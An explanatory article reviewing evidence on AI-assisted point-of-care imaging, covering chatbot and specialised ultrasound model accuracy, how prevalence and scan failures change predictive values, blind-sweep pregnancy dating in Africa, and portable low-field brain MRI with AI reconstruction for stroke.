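A clinician without dedicated software could also upload an ultrasound image to a general-purpose chatbot. Fettahoğlu, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *From Anatomy to Pathology*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 92 still images from textbooks. When they told the model where the probe had been, it named the view correctly in 88% of images. But it missed or mislabelled the disease in 26 of 58 abnormal images and reported disease in 16 of 34 normal ones. A chatbot that correctly names the view and the organs can therefore seem more competent than it is. The test images were clear, and the model may have seen some of them in training, so it would probably do worse on blurred images from a real clinic.

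Some findings depend on movement, which a still image can't show. One is lung sliding, the shimmer of the lung's surface during breathing. Its absence can mean that air has leaked in around the lung. In the preprint *Morphology, Not Motion*, Lee, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues (2026) gave several models ten frames from each of 125 lung cases. Some models recognised B-lines and consolidation well, but none judged sliding reliably.

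Most models also had high F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value, on a combined test for effusion and consolidation low at the back of the chest. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the large share of positive cases. If 80% of cases are positive, a program that labels every case positive gets an F1 of 0.89. The models' answers also agreed little more than chance would predict, so consulting a second chatbot could confuse a clinician as easily as reassure them.

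Other tests had more favourable results. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 48 of 53 ultrasound questions correctly. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, the same model solved about 73% of 94 cases, while the median human accuracy was 59%. But these tests used radiology questions and worked-up cases, and some of the cases also included CT or MRI images. A nurse with one clip of a breathless patient can give the model much less information.

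Models trained specifically on ultrasound are more promising. *EchoAlign* (2026) learns about each part of the heart from sentences describing it in past reports. Across ten outside datasets, it classified findings better on average than five other public models. But even specialised models can lose accuracy on unfamiliar equipment. Kumar and Blaivas report that models trained on one maker's full-size scanners often do worse on handheld devices.

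### What a result means in a given clinic

Suppose that software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. These figures don't come from any product. The table shows the results for 1,000 people with usable scans in a clinic where the condition is common and in one where it is rare.

| | 30% have the condition | 4% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 270 | 36 |
| Missed cases | 30 | 4 |
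| False positives | 105 | 144 |
| True negatives | 595 | 816 |
| Chance that a positive is right | 72% | 20% |
| Chance that a negative is right | 95.2% | 99.5% |

In the low-risk clinic, four out of five positives are false alarms, so a positive result is a reason to arrange a better test. Negative results there are 99.5% accurate, but they add only a little reassurance because 96% of the patients were free of the condition before the scan. In the high-risk clinic, about one in 21 people with a negative result has the condition, which is a lot if the scan is the only reason to send a breathless patient home.

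The same calculation casts doubt on the claim in *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* that a positive result reliably confirms a weak heart. The review cites an intensive care study by Gallant and colleagues in which automated readings had 90% specificity and 56–70% sensitivity for an ejection fraction of 40% or less. At 63% sensitivity, the middle of that range, a positive result would be right 73% of the time if 30% of patients had a weak heart, and 41% of the time if 10% did.

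All this assumes that everyone gets a usable scan. If 45% of scans are usable, as with complete heart studies in rural Australia, software that catches 90% of the cases in usable scans finds only about 40% of all cases (0.45 × 0.90). If 72% are usable, as with parasternal images there, it finds about 65%.

In the high-risk clinic, 300 people have the condition. If 45% of scans are usable, 165 of these people get no result, and the software misreads the scans of only 13 or 14. A clinic in this position would find far more cases by improving its scanning than by improving its software, because raising the share of usable scans to 72% would find another 73 people, while perfect software would find only the 13 or 14.

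A clinic can find the cases it would otherwise miss by sending everyone without a result for a full scan, but referrals rise quickly. If 45% of scans were usable in the low-risk clinic, 550 of the 1,000 people would have no result and 81 would have a positive one, so 631 would need referral. Kane and colleagues' process worked with so few expert reviews partly because the students' scans were nearly always readable.

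The calculation also assumes that sick people are as likely as healthy people to have a usable scan, but they may be less likely. The review of handheld scanning lists obesity, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and mechanical ventilation among the things that spoil heart views, and breathless patients often have at least one of them. In the student study, two of the 28 patients with weak hearts seem to be missing from the accuracy figures, compared with roughly 12 of the other 468. This is a higher proportion, though the numbers are too small to prove anything. If only 35% of the sick patients had usable scans, the software would find about 32% of cases instead of 40%. An effusion may make a usable scan more likely, because fluid lets sound through and can make the area behind it easier to see.

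### Questions to put to an accuracy claim

Non-specialists vary widely, so readers should check who did the scanning and how much practice they had. The family doctors in *Diagnostic Accuracy of AI-Assisted Focused Cardiac Ultrasound (FOCUS) in Primary Care* had six months of training and more than 50 supervised examinations. *Point-of-care AI-enhanced novice echocardiography for screening heart failure (PANES-HF)* used a beginner, a study coordinator who had spent two weeks with sonographers. Because she was the only one, her results may reflect her own aptitude. Neither study shows what a nurse can do after a one-day course.

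It also matters which patients the researchers included and how many had the condition. *Convolutional automatic identification of B-lines and interstitial syndrome in lung ultrasound images* reports that several models correctly classified all 16 test clips, eight from healthy lungs and eight from diseased ones. With only eight diseased clips, a perfect score is compatible with a true sensitivity of 63%. Testing on clearly healthy and clearly diseased lungs also leaves out the borderline cases that are hard to classify in practice.

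An accuracy figure based only on good clips applies only to patients who yield good clips, so excluding everyone else can hide the failures that a clinic most needs to know about. A useful report gives the number of people the users tried to scan, how many of them got no result, and how many of those turned out to be ill.

The last thing to check is what the researchers counted as the correct answer. If experts judge the same clip that the software read, they can't detect disease that the scan failed to capture. A clip that misses fluid looks normal to both, and the software's reading is counted as correct. Even a skilled lung scan misses some disease. In the pooled studies that Nazarian and colleagues cite, lung ultrasound detected 91% of the effusions and 92% of the consolidations visible on CT. A separate test, such as CT or a full heart ultrasound by a specialist, can catch errors in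 both the scan and the reading, either of which could mislead a front-line clinician.

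## Dating a pregnancy where there is no sonographer

Gestational age is how far along a pregnancy is, counted in weeks and days from the start of the last menstrual period. Midwives need it to time tests and treatments, to recognise labour that starts too early, and to tell whether a baby is small for its age or just younger than expected. Many women are unsure when their last period began, so sonographers estimate the age from the size of the fetus. They find the exact ultrasound slices that show the head, abdomen and thigh bone, measure each body part, and compare the results with a growth chart. This method, called fetal biometry, takes months of supervised practice to learn.

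The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a scan before 24 weeks for every pregnant woman. Jeffrey Stringer, an obstetrician at the University of North Carolina (UNC), wrote that this remains "largely aspirational" in many low- and middle-income countries, as Healio (2024) reports. Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues (2022) report in *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* that up to half of pregnant women in developing countries get no scan.

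Beginners who scan the heart often fail because they can't find the right slice. A blind sweep avoids this problem because the user only moves the probe along fixed paths, and software estimates gestational age from the video.

### From sweep to date

Google researchers and their partners in Zambia and North Carolina built the system that Gomes and colleagues describe. It works in five steps:

1. The user draws the probe across the abdomen six times, three times vertically and three times horizontally.
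2. The software cuts each video into shorter sequences.
3. A neural network processes the pixels of each sequence and produces an age in days, plus a score for how reliable that estimate is likely to be.
4. The software combines the estimates into a single gestational age.
5. If a sweep gets a low score, the software can ask the user to repeat it.

An Android phone can do this without an internet connection, in under three seconds after a sweep ends.

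Google's network learned from sonographers' videos of pregnancies whose age was already on record. It does not measure the head or the thigh bone. An earlier approach did measure the head. Kumari and Meena (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*, trace the idea to a 2018 study in Ethiopia, in which software found the fetal head in the sweep and estimated its circumference. An expert could check whether the software's outline of the head followed the skull, whereas Google's network produces only a number and a score.

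Pregnancy dating requires more reliance on the AI than other uses of bedside ultrasound, because the midwife may see no image she can interpret and has little else to check the answer against. A report of dry lungs would have conflicted with the Swedish patient's swollen legs, but if a woman at 33 weeks is given an estimate of 31, nothing obvious contradicts it. Measuring her abdomen with a tape would catch only a large error. The date of birth doesn't show whether the estimate was right either, because healthy pregnancies vary in length. A midwife could therefore use the tool for years without learning how often it was wrong. An explanation displayed beside the estimate would help only if it contained something she could verify.

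The operator can judge whether she followed the paths and kept the probe on the skin, and the score helps somewhat with what she can't judge herself. Gomes and colleagues found that errors were smaller when the score was higher. But a clear video of an unusually small fetus might still produce a wrong age with a high score.

### How accurate the sweeps have been

In the first large test, 4,695 pregnant volunteers in North Carolina and Zambia had blind sweeps alongside standard measurements, according to Health Imaging. The researchers trained a network on part of the data and tested it on three other groups: a random sample, women who had conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and women whom midwives had scanned with a cheap handheld probe. The IVF group is especially useful because the clinic knows the date of conception, so the network's estimates can be checked against a date that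 does not depend on ultrasound. The researchers concluded that the network was about as accurate as trained sonographers, according to Radiology Business.

Gomes and colleagues also used data from North Carolina and Zambia. Their novices had eight hours of training. The comparison in every row below is with an expert sonographer's biometry on a standard machine.

| Who did the sweeps, and with what | Women | Software: mean absolute error | Biometry: mean absolute error |
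|---|---|---|---|
| Sonographers, standard machine | 406 | 3.8 days | 5.2 days |
| Sonographers, handheld probe | 104 | 3.3 days | 3.8 days |
| Novices, standard machine | 112 | 4.4 days | 4.8 days |
| Novices, handheld probe | 56 | 5.0 days | 4.7 days |

The researchers had decided in advance that the software could be at most one day worse than biometry. It met that standard for novices and for handheld probes overall. The result in the last row, which is the closest to a clinic without a sonographer, is less conclusive. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 day better than biometry to 1.7 days worse, so with only 56 women the study could not rule out that the software was more than one day worse.

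*Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age From Blind Ultrasound Sweeps* (2024), led by Stringer, is the study that tested this combination properly. Novices in Zambia and North Carolina used a Butterfly handheld probe with the software built in. UNC's *AI-enabled device revolutionizes pregnancy care* says one day of training was enough. The 400 women had joined in the first trimester, when fetuses of the same age differ little in size, so the researchers had a good reference date for each pregnancy. The mean absolute error was 3.2 days for the novices and 3.0 days for expert sonographers. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that 90.7% of the novices' estimates and 92.5% of the experts' were within a week of the reference date. For both groups, 99.8% were within two weeks, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2024). The gap between novices and experts was wider in women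 with a body mass index of 30 or more, at 0.7 days.

Stringer has a stake in the result. UNC School of Medicine's *UNC innovation in AI-enabled ultrasound receives FDA clearance* (2026) names him as one of the tool's three inventors, and the university licensed the tool to Butterfly Network, which also supplied the study's probes and helped build the software into them. These ties are a reason to give extra weight to tests by other groups.

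One such test appeared in July 2026. Angelica Willis of Google Research and her colleagues tested their own network on 192 women in Chicago and 193 in Nairobi, all between 16 and 36 weeks pregnant. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports a mean absolute error of 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 days for the standard clinical estimate. The network's error was 4.1 days in Chicago and 4.3 in Nairobi. The test isn't fully independent of Gomes and colleagues' work, because Google's network was trained on the same North Carolina and Zambia data collection they used.

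Before the test, the researchers also adapted the network with scans from another 120 women in Chicago, half for training and half for checking. None of the adaptation data came from Nairobi, so the result there is a good sign that the network works in new places. But the main figures are for the adapted network, so a health ministry buying such a tool would need to know how well it works without adaptation, or who would collect the local scans.

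The five operators had never used ultrasound. The two in Chicago got a handout, spoken instructions and a short demonstration, and the software rejected 7.9% of their sweeps. The three in Nairobi had six hours of hands-on training, and the software rejected 1.8% of theirs. Better training is the obvious explanation, but with only two operators in Chicago, one less skilled operator could also have raised the rate there.

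A woman can still get a result if some of her sweeps are rejected. If each woman had six sweeps and rejections were random, 39% of women in Chicago and 10% in Nairobi would have had at least one rejected sweep. Most would still have had plenty of usable video. When Gomes and colleagues used only two of the six sweeps, the average error rose by no more than 0.2 days.

Ordinary clinics may have a higher rejection rate than the one in Nairobi. Kumari and Meena describe a pilot in Sierra Leone in which 81 health workers at seven facilities carried out 2,315 sweep examinations with a smartphone-based device. Only 83.8% of the sweeps were good enough for software or a remote expert to analyse. More skilled workers made better sweeps, as did those who had tutorial videos. A clinic that plans its service around the Nairobi rate could therefore face many more repeat scans and referrals than it expected.

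### What 4.2 days means for one woman

A midwife has to act on a single estimate, which can be off by much more than the average error of 4.2 days. If the errors average out to zero and follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the standard deviation is 4.2 ÷ 0.8, or about 5.3 days. About 95% of readings would then fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true age, or roughly 10 days either way. If nothing else is known about her dates, a woman whose result is "34 weeks 0 days" is probably between 32 weeks 4 days and 35 weeks 3 days pregnant.

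Stringer's figures suggest that the bell curve is a fair approximation. A bell curve with an average error of 3.2 days would put 92% of estimates within a week and nearly all within two weeks, close to the 90.7% and 99.8% in the study. The standard clinical estimates in Chicago and Nairobi varied too, by about 11 days either way on the same calculation.

Whether 10 days matters depends on how close the reading is to the cut-off for a decision:

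| Distance from reading to cut-off | Chance that the true age is on the other side |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 50% |
| 3 days | 28% |
| 7 days | 9% |
| 10 days | 3% |
| 14 days | 0.4% |

Booking the next antenatal visit has no sharp cut-off, so an error of 10 days does little harm. The timing of low-dose aspirin is also fairly flexible. WHO recommends it for women at raised risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, preferably starting before 20 weeks. If the reading is 17 weeks, it is practically certain that the woman still has time. At 19 weeks 4 days, there is a 28% chance that she has already passed 20 weeks, but the limit is a preference, so starting a few days late probably does little harm.

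Decisions near the end of pregnancy need more accurate dating. Doctors commonly use a limit of about 34 weeks for steroid injections that help a premature baby's lungs, and they can't tell from a reading of exactly 34 weeks which side of that limit the woman is on. Timing a planned delivery is harder still. A baby born before 37 weeks is premature, so a doctor may want to be confident that the pregnancy has passed that point. The reading would have to be at least 38 weeks 3 days for the whole 95% range to lie beyond 37 weeks. UNC advises against using the tool after 37 weeks, so a doctor can't get that confidence from one late reading.

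An earlier reading can help the midwife judge whether a woman has reached 37 weeks. The error stays the same size as the midwife counts forward, because the due date stays fixed. With Stringer's average error of 3.2 days, the range is about 8 days either way. If a reading put the pregnancy at 20 weeks 0 days, the woman has very probably passed 37 weeks once the count from that reading reaches 38 weeks 1 day. Dating the pregnancy early and keeping that date is therefore better than scanning again near the end.

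Keeping the first date also helps the midwife spot a baby that is growing too slowly. If a second sweep six weeks later puts the pregnancy only four weeks further on, the baby may be small for its age. Replacing the first date with the second would make the baby look a normal size.

One assumption behind the 10-day range, that the error is the same throughout pregnancy, is doubtful for late pregnancies. Gomes and colleagues found that errors tended to grow as pregnancy advanced, both for the software and for biometry, so an average across 16 to 36 weeks probably understates the error at 34 weeks. If the mean absolute error at that stage were 5.5 days, the range would be 13 or 14 days either way.

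In Gomes's study, the errors did not average out to zero. When novices used the handheld probe, the software's estimates were on average 3.8 days too low, with a standard deviation of 5.4 days. A woman whose reading is 34 weeks 0 days would therefore most likely be at 34 weeks 4 days, with a range from about 33 to 36 weeks. The software may not be the only cause, because biometry was also 3.4 days too low in the same women, which suggests that either the fetuses were small or the reference dates were wrong. In Zambia, those dates came only from each woman's first scan, which was often late in pregnancy.

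### Pregnancies that the accuracy figures leave out

AuntMinnie's *AI-powered ultrasound tool aids novices in obstetric imaging* says that Stringer's study enrolled women with a live, single fetus and no known anomaly. These conditions are sensible for a first trial, but a midwife without a sonographer cannot easily check them. To know whether the published accuracy applies to her patient, she would need to know that there is only one fetus, with a heartbeat and normal anatomy, which is much of what an ordinary scan is for. She would also need a rough gestational age, because the tool works only within a certain range. A woman who arrives at 39 weeks without knowing her dates is outside that range, and she may be the one who most needs an estimate.

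A short look for the heartbeat can confirm that the fetus is alive, and an abdominal tape measurement gives a rough age. The gaps around twins and anomalies are harder to close. The 3.2-day error can't be used to predict what the software would report for twins, and the user might have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

A correct date also does not show where the placenta is, how much fluid surrounds the fetus, or whether the baby is lying head down. WHO's reasons for recommending an early scan include finding anomalies and multiple pregnancies as well as dating. A woman who has had a blind sweep could easily believe she has had the recommended scan, and a clinic might record it as one.

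Developers are trying to get more information from the same video. Gates Foundation (2025) slides list algorithms for the baby's position, its weight, multiple pregnancy, fluid volume, placenta location and pre-eclampsia. Gomes and colleagues tested one that detects whether the baby is in any position other than head down. It detected 61 of 65 such babies (94%) and correctly identified 97% of the others as head down. About 11% of the women in that test had a baby in an abnormal position, but the usual figure at term is 3–4%. At that rate, and with the same accuracy, only a little over half of positive results would be correct. A midwife can check such a result more easily than a date, by feeling the abdomen or arranging a full scan.

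### What front-line staff expect

Della Ripa, Santos and Walker (2025), in *AI-enabled obstetric point-of-care ultrasound as an emerging technology*, asked 41 people for their views on a prototype ultrasound device. Most were midwives, doctors or researchers with experience in African health care. They heard a description of the device, but none of them tried it. It would report gestational age, the number of fetuses, the placenta's position, the amount of fluid and the baby's position, so their views concern a more capable tool than one that only gives a date.

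Midwives liked the idea of automatic dating because many of their patients don't know their dates. But dating came tenth of 15 items when staff were asked, before the software was described to them, what it should assess. In that survey, 70% rated gestational age as very important, compared with 87.5% for the heartbeat and 85% each for multiple pregnancy and the placenta's position.

Several participants feared that staff would rely on the machine and stop thinking for themselves. A nurse-educator asked, "how will the midwife confirm that this machine has told me the right thing?" Others wanted midwives to learn conventional scanning first, so that they could also interpret images themselves. That would let them check the software's results, but it would require much of the training that the blind sweep is meant to avoid.

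Mothers expect to see the baby. One midwife predicted that women would ask how she could say all was well when they had not seen her look for the head. In the survey, 82.5% of respondents thought that conventional bedside ultrasound would increase trust between staff and patients, but only 60% thought the AI version would. One advantage of showing less of the fetus is that it is harder to use the scan to find out the baby's sex. A clinic could partly address both concerns by showing the mother the heartbeat before starting the sweeps.

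The participants were most emphatic about referral. A scan that finds a problem helps only if there is somewhere to send the woman and a way to get her there. One doctor said that after a false alarm, a family has to find the money for a journey of perhaps 70 km and more tests, only to hear that nothing is wrong. Another asked who would be responsible if a doctor delivered a baby early because the device gave a wrong result. These are opinions about a hypothetical device, from people the researchers recruited largely through their own contacts. But the participants know the conditions in the clinics, such as whether an ambulance is available, which an accuracy study would not measure.

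### The American clearance

Butterfly's tool, which the FDA cleared on 27 March 2026, uses the UNC invention. According to AuntMinnie, the user enters the fundal height (the tape measurement from the pubic bone to the top of the womb), applies gel and performs guided sweeps. Reuters' *AI ultrasound pregnancy tool gets US approval* (2026) reports that an estimate takes less than two minutes, that the tool is for pregnancies between 16 and 37 weeks, and that clinics in Malawi and Uganda already have it. These details come from the company.

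Fundal height could serve as a rough check on the software's estimate, because after about 20 weeks the height in centimetres is usually close to the number of weeks. A midwife who measures 24 cm should question an estimate of 33 weeks. But if the software uses fundal height in its calculation, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the estimate is right.

The tool cannot date a pregnancy before 16 weeks. That leaves eight weeks to meet WHO's target of a scan before 24 weeks, and only four to date a pregnancy before the preferred limit for starting aspirin. A woman who comes to her first appointment at 12 weeks, as midwives ask, has to come back before the tool can date her pregnancy.

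### Studies under way in Africa

A pilot in Zambia is putting the UNC tool into six antenatal clinics around Lusaka. *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) describes how nurses, midwives and clinical officers learn to find the fetal heartbeat and then perform the sweeps. They tell the woman her due date and write it on her antenatal card and in the clinic's register, where it guides her care. The product's American clearance, which does not bind Zambian clinics, excludes using the date to guide care. The difference matters because the date is written on the card without a margin of error. A doctor who reads "34 weeks" a month later cannot know that it might mean 33 or 35 unless the midwife also wrote down how and when she got it.

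The pilot's researchers visit about every four months. They time the scans, interview staff, and ask women whether anyone explained the result and if they understood it. This should show whether a busy clinic can keep the service going. The pilot is based on the assumption that more accurate dating will lead to better care, but it is not designed to test this. It also does not include a second, independent dating of each pregnancy.

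Swarray Deen, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, describe a study that does include one. They plan to enrol 969 women at 13 facilities in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa and test a different product, ScanNav FetalCheck. In a retrospective test on women in Australia, India and the UK, the software's average error was 1.7 days at 14 to 18 weeks of pregnancy and 2.8 days at 18 to 24 weeks, but nobody had tested it prospectively in ordinary clinics or on African pregnancies.

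Each woman joins at 11 to 13 weeks, when a sonographer measures the fetus from head to bottom to set the reference date. A midwife with one day's training then does six sweeps. The woman returns in a randomly chosen week between 14 and 27 for another round. Unlike Stringer's study, this one accepts twins, although it excludes pregnancies with major anomalies. The early reference date is a strength, but it means everyone in the study came for care early. The study also stops before 28 weeks, so it can't show how well the software estimates gestational age for women who first seek care in late pregnancy.

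The researchers will also check how well the software identifies women who are less than 20 weeks pregnant, since this could determine who is offered aspirin. Overall accuracy will probably look high. If the second visits are spread evenly over 14 weeks, even software with an average error of 4.2 days would classify about 96% of women correctly, because most would be far from the 20-week cut-off. The error rate among women within a week of the cut-off will be more useful.

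Work on the first trimester has also begun in London. Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, had two experienced sonographers measure each fetus separately and ran the software twice in each examination. They treated the true age as unknown instead of assuming that either sonographer was right. If software proves reliable at this stage, a midwife could date a pregnancy at the first visit, while there is still time to start aspirin.

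The check missing from the Zambian clinics could be simple. A sonographer could re-date a random sample of the women soon after their sweeps, without seeing the first result. Large differences between the two results would reveal a faulty probe, poor technique or a biased estimate, which midwives are unlikely to notice from one patient at a time.

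## Using portable brain MRI in an emergency

Portable brain MRI usually gives a front-line doctor an image without an interpretation, and in an emergency the treatment depends on what someone sees in that image. This differs from a blind ultrasound sweep, which gives a midwife a date for the pregnancy but almost no images she can interpret.

Stroke is the main example. In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery and the brain tissue beyond it starts to die. In a haemorrhagic stroke, a blood vessel bursts and bleeds into the brain. Both can cause the same sudden weakness or loss of speech, as can a stroke mimic such as a seizure or a migraine. Clot-dissolving drugs can help in an ischaemic stroke but make bleeding worse, so doctors scan the head before giving them, usually with CT. CT is fast and shows fresh blood well, but it often misses an ischaemic stroke in its early hours. Hospital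 MRI detects those strokes much better, but it needs a shielded room, trained technologists and a patient well enough to go there.

### What a weak magnet gives up and what it gains

Much of the research on portable ultra-low-field MRI uses the Swoop, a scanner from the American company Hyperfine. Its 0.064-tesla magnet is about 23 times weaker than a 1.5-tesla hospital magnet, and its signal-to-noise ratio is lower by at least the same factor. Repeating the measurement partly cancels out random noise, but doubling the ratio this way takes four times as long. Collecting signal from larger blocks of tissue is quicker but loses detail.

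According to *Potential application of ultra-low field portable MRI in the ICU*, a Canadian study, the Swoop's slices are 5.8 mm thick in the sequence most sensitive to early stroke. A lesion 3 mm across fills only about half that thickness, so the scanner blends its signal with that of the healthy tissue beside it, and the lesion may be indistinguishable from noise.

The portable scanner is convenient because it runs from an ordinary socket and staff can bring it to the bed. Mazurek, Cahn and colleagues (2021), in *Portable, bedside, low-field magnetic resonance imaging for evaluation of intracerebral hemorrhage*, timed five intensive care patients on the portable scanner and five on hospital scanners. The two main sequences took longer on the portable scanner (16.5 minutes, compared with under five), but the whole process was shorter (30 minutes, compared with 68) because staff did not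 have to move the patient to another department and back. During the portable scans, patients stayed connected to their drips and monitors, and ventilators and infusion pumps kept working.

Front-line staff still have to make safety checks, because the scanner has a magnet, though a weak one, and sends radio pulses into the head. Before scanning, staff should ask about pacemakers, other implants and metal fragments. They should also keep visitors and other staff with pacemakers outside the area where the field exceeds 5 gauss, a common safety limit. Mazurek and colleagues report that, for this scanner, the area is a circle 158 cm across.

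The patient also has to fit into the scanner and lie still. In the 2021 study, nine of 119 examinations of stroke patients failed because the patient's build kept the head from going in far enough, and movement spoiled six more. In a later study of 110 patients, four did not complete the scan because their condition worsened, so someone has to watch the patient throughout. The accuracy figures from both studies exclude these failures.

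### AI that builds the picture and AI that reads it

Older software uses fixed formulas to turn the scanner's radio measurements into a picture. AI reconstruction uses a network trained on many earlier scans to suppress noise or fill in missing detail, based on what brains usually look like. Enhancement software does something similar to a finished picture to make it look more like a hospital scan, but neither it nor AI reconstruction reports findings.

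Hyperfine's Optive AI software helps to reconstruct images that trained physicians can interpret, according to Shryock's *Portable MRI shows promise for detecting strokes in emergency settings, study finds* (2026). HospiMedica's *Portable MRI System Accelerates Emergency Brain Imaging and Triage* (2026) reports that the American clearance also relies on a trained physician to interpret them. So when Hyperfine calls the scanner "AI-powered", it does not mean that the scanner can recognise a stroke.

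AI reconstruction can still affect the diagnosis. The measurements may fit two pictures equally well, one with a small bright spot and one with only noise. If spots like that were rare in the training scans, a network trained to minimise average error will tend to dim or remove the spot. A network trained to produce realistic detail can do the opposite and turn noise into something that looks like tissue. Comparing the picture with the raw measurements won't reveal either error, because both pictures fit them.

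The usual quality scores can also miss these errors. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, reviewed 263 studies, which were not specific to low-field scanners. They calculated that erasing a 0.1 mL stroke would change a standard score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, by about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a rise of only 0.7% in the average squared error. The change is small because the score averages over the whole image and the lesion takes up less than a ten-thousandth of the brain. Only 18 of the studies recorded both a score of this kind and human readers' assessments of the same data, and none of the named datasets covered acute stroke or bleeding. The review shows that researchers could easily overlook an erased lesion, but it doesn't measure how often lesions are erased in practice.

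Programs that enhance low-field scans can add false detail. *Enhancing Ultra-low-field MRI with Segmentation-guided Adversarial Learning* (2026) describes a scan with no signal around the patient's nose, where the enhancement programs filled the gap with features. This error is unlikely to cause harm at the nose but could if it occurred inside the brain.

Harper, Cherukuri and colleagues (2021) worked with a children's hospital in Uganda to study infants with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain (*Assessing the utility of low resolution brain imaging*). They degraded CT images to imitate poor scans, enhanced them with AI, and asked three paediatric neurosurgeons whether they could plan treatment from them. Enhancement made the images look more useful but introduced structural errors that could mislead a surgeon. Harper and colleagues concluded that the unenhanced, poor-quality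 image might be safer. The study used altered CT images rather than low-field MRI, but the result shows why doctors' preference for a sharper picture is not evidence that it is more accurate.

Enhancement may still turn out to help. Borkar, Jeggari and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Field and Portable MRI for Acute Ischemic Stroke*, cite a program that raised the correlation between stroke volumes on low-field and hospital scans from 0.46 to 0.85. Large strokes influence that correlation most, so it could rise even if the program erased some small ones. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) suggests showing a map of uncertain areas beside the picture, but accepts that invented features may not be entirely avoidable. If the scanner can also save an unenhanced picture, the reader should check that a finding appears on both.

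### How well experts find strokes

The key MRI sequence for early stroke is diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI), which detects how freely water moves. Within minutes of a blockage, water starts to collect inside the damaged cells, where it moves less, and the area looks bright. The Swoop's original DWI measured movement in only one direction. Nerve fibres also restrict water in some directions, so healthy fibres could hide a stroke or look like one. A newer version averages measurements from three directions, which makes the fibres fade while the stroke stays bright.

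AuntMinnie's *Portable, ultralow-field MRI improves stroke diagnosis* reports a study that used the one-direction version on 66 emergency patients at three American centres. Three radiologists read the scans. Each had more than ten years' experience with stroke MRI and received extra training on low-field images.

Sorby-Adams, Pinter and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Detection of Acute Ischemic Stroke With Low-Field MRI*, tested both versions in 95 patients, 62 with ischaemic stroke and 33 with mimics. Two of the researchers, again with more than ten years' experience, read the scans. The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages.

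| Study and sequence | Strokes found | Patients without stroke correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 66-patient study, one direction | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 25 of 26 (96.2%) |
| Sorby-Adams, one direction | 43 of 55 (78.2%) | 30 of 31 (96.8%) |
| Sorby-Adams, three directions | 19 of 20 (95%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Sorby-Adams and colleagues reused patients from the earlier study, so the two studies are not independent. The three-direction result looks much better but comes from very few people. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 71.5% to 99.9%, and with ten patients correctly cleared, the true specificity could be as low as 69%. The counts add up to 30 patients, but the paper lists only 28 who had that sequence. The paper's abstract calls the 78.2% and 95% figures positive predictive values, but the results section gives them as sensitivities.

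The study's best-known claim is that the three-direction sequence had 100% sensitivity (confidence interval 95.9–100%) and 100% specificity (91.8–100%) for lesions above 1 mL. These figures are calculated per lesion, not per patient, and one patient can have several lesions, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. A 1 mL lesion is fairly large, at least 12 mm across at its widest point. With the one-direction sequence, sensitivity for lesions of that size was only 70%.

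Results for smaller lesions are harder to interpret. Sorby-Adams and colleagues give a cut-off of 0.4 mL for the newer sequence, with 86% sensitivity and 83% specificity. These percentages seem to describe how well size separates the lesions that readers saw from those they missed. They do not mean that a reader has an 86% chance of seeing a 0.4 mL stroke.

The smallest lesion that the readers detected had a volume of 0.15 mL and, according to the paper, a maximum diameter of 2.8 mm. These figures are inconsistent, because a sphere 2.8 mm across has a volume of only about 0.01 mL, and a lesion of 0.15 mL must be at least 6.6 mm across at its widest point. The larger size would fit other results better. Borkar and colleagues describe a pilot study in which the Swoop missed four of 12 strokes, and all four were smaller than 6 mm. In an early study from 2022, *Portable, low-field magnetic resonance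 imaging enables highly accessible and dynamic bedside evaluation*, it detected 45 of 50 confirmed strokes, and Borkar and colleagues report that the missed ones measured 4 to 10 mm.

Hyperfine's publicity makes the results sound more certain than they are. Its *Accelerate Stroke Care* advertises detection of strokes "as small as 2.8 mm" and 100% accuracy in telling strokes from mimics, although the readers missed one stroke in 20. Shryock's article, based on the company's announcement, credits the new scanner with the 100% result for strokes above 1 mL. But only one patient with a mimic was scanned on that machine, so the study provides almost no evidence about its false alarms.

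Hyperfine supplied the scanners and employs two of the study's authors, and a third author founded the company and owns shares in it. Sorby-Adams and colleagues state that the company had no part in designing the study, but they also list a Hyperfine employee as a contributor to the design.

A stroke's location matters as well as its size. The Canadian study recommends against using the scanner to look for strokes in the brainstem or cerebellum, at the back and base of the brain, because image faults are common there. Strokes in these areas can cause dizziness and unsteadiness, which a front-line doctor may already find hard to interpret.

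Low-field MRI may still be much better than CT for ischaemic stroke. Borkar and colleagues cite a study of minor strokes in which CT showed only 122 of 304 lesions detected by a mobile 0.23-tesla MRI scanner. A 0.064-tesla scanner is weaker and may not do as well. About four in five of the 11 studies in their review had a high risk of bias, mostly because of how the researchers chose patients.

### Faster scans in a randomised trial

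*PRIME* (2026), a trial at one American emergency department, tested whether portable MRI saves time. Researchers randomly assigned 68 patients to have both a portable and a conventional scan, and 32 to have only a conventional scan. The median time from ordering the scan to starting it was 1.28 hours in the portable group and 7.76 hours in the conventional-only group. Neuroradiologists judged 94% of the portable scans adequate for diagnosis.

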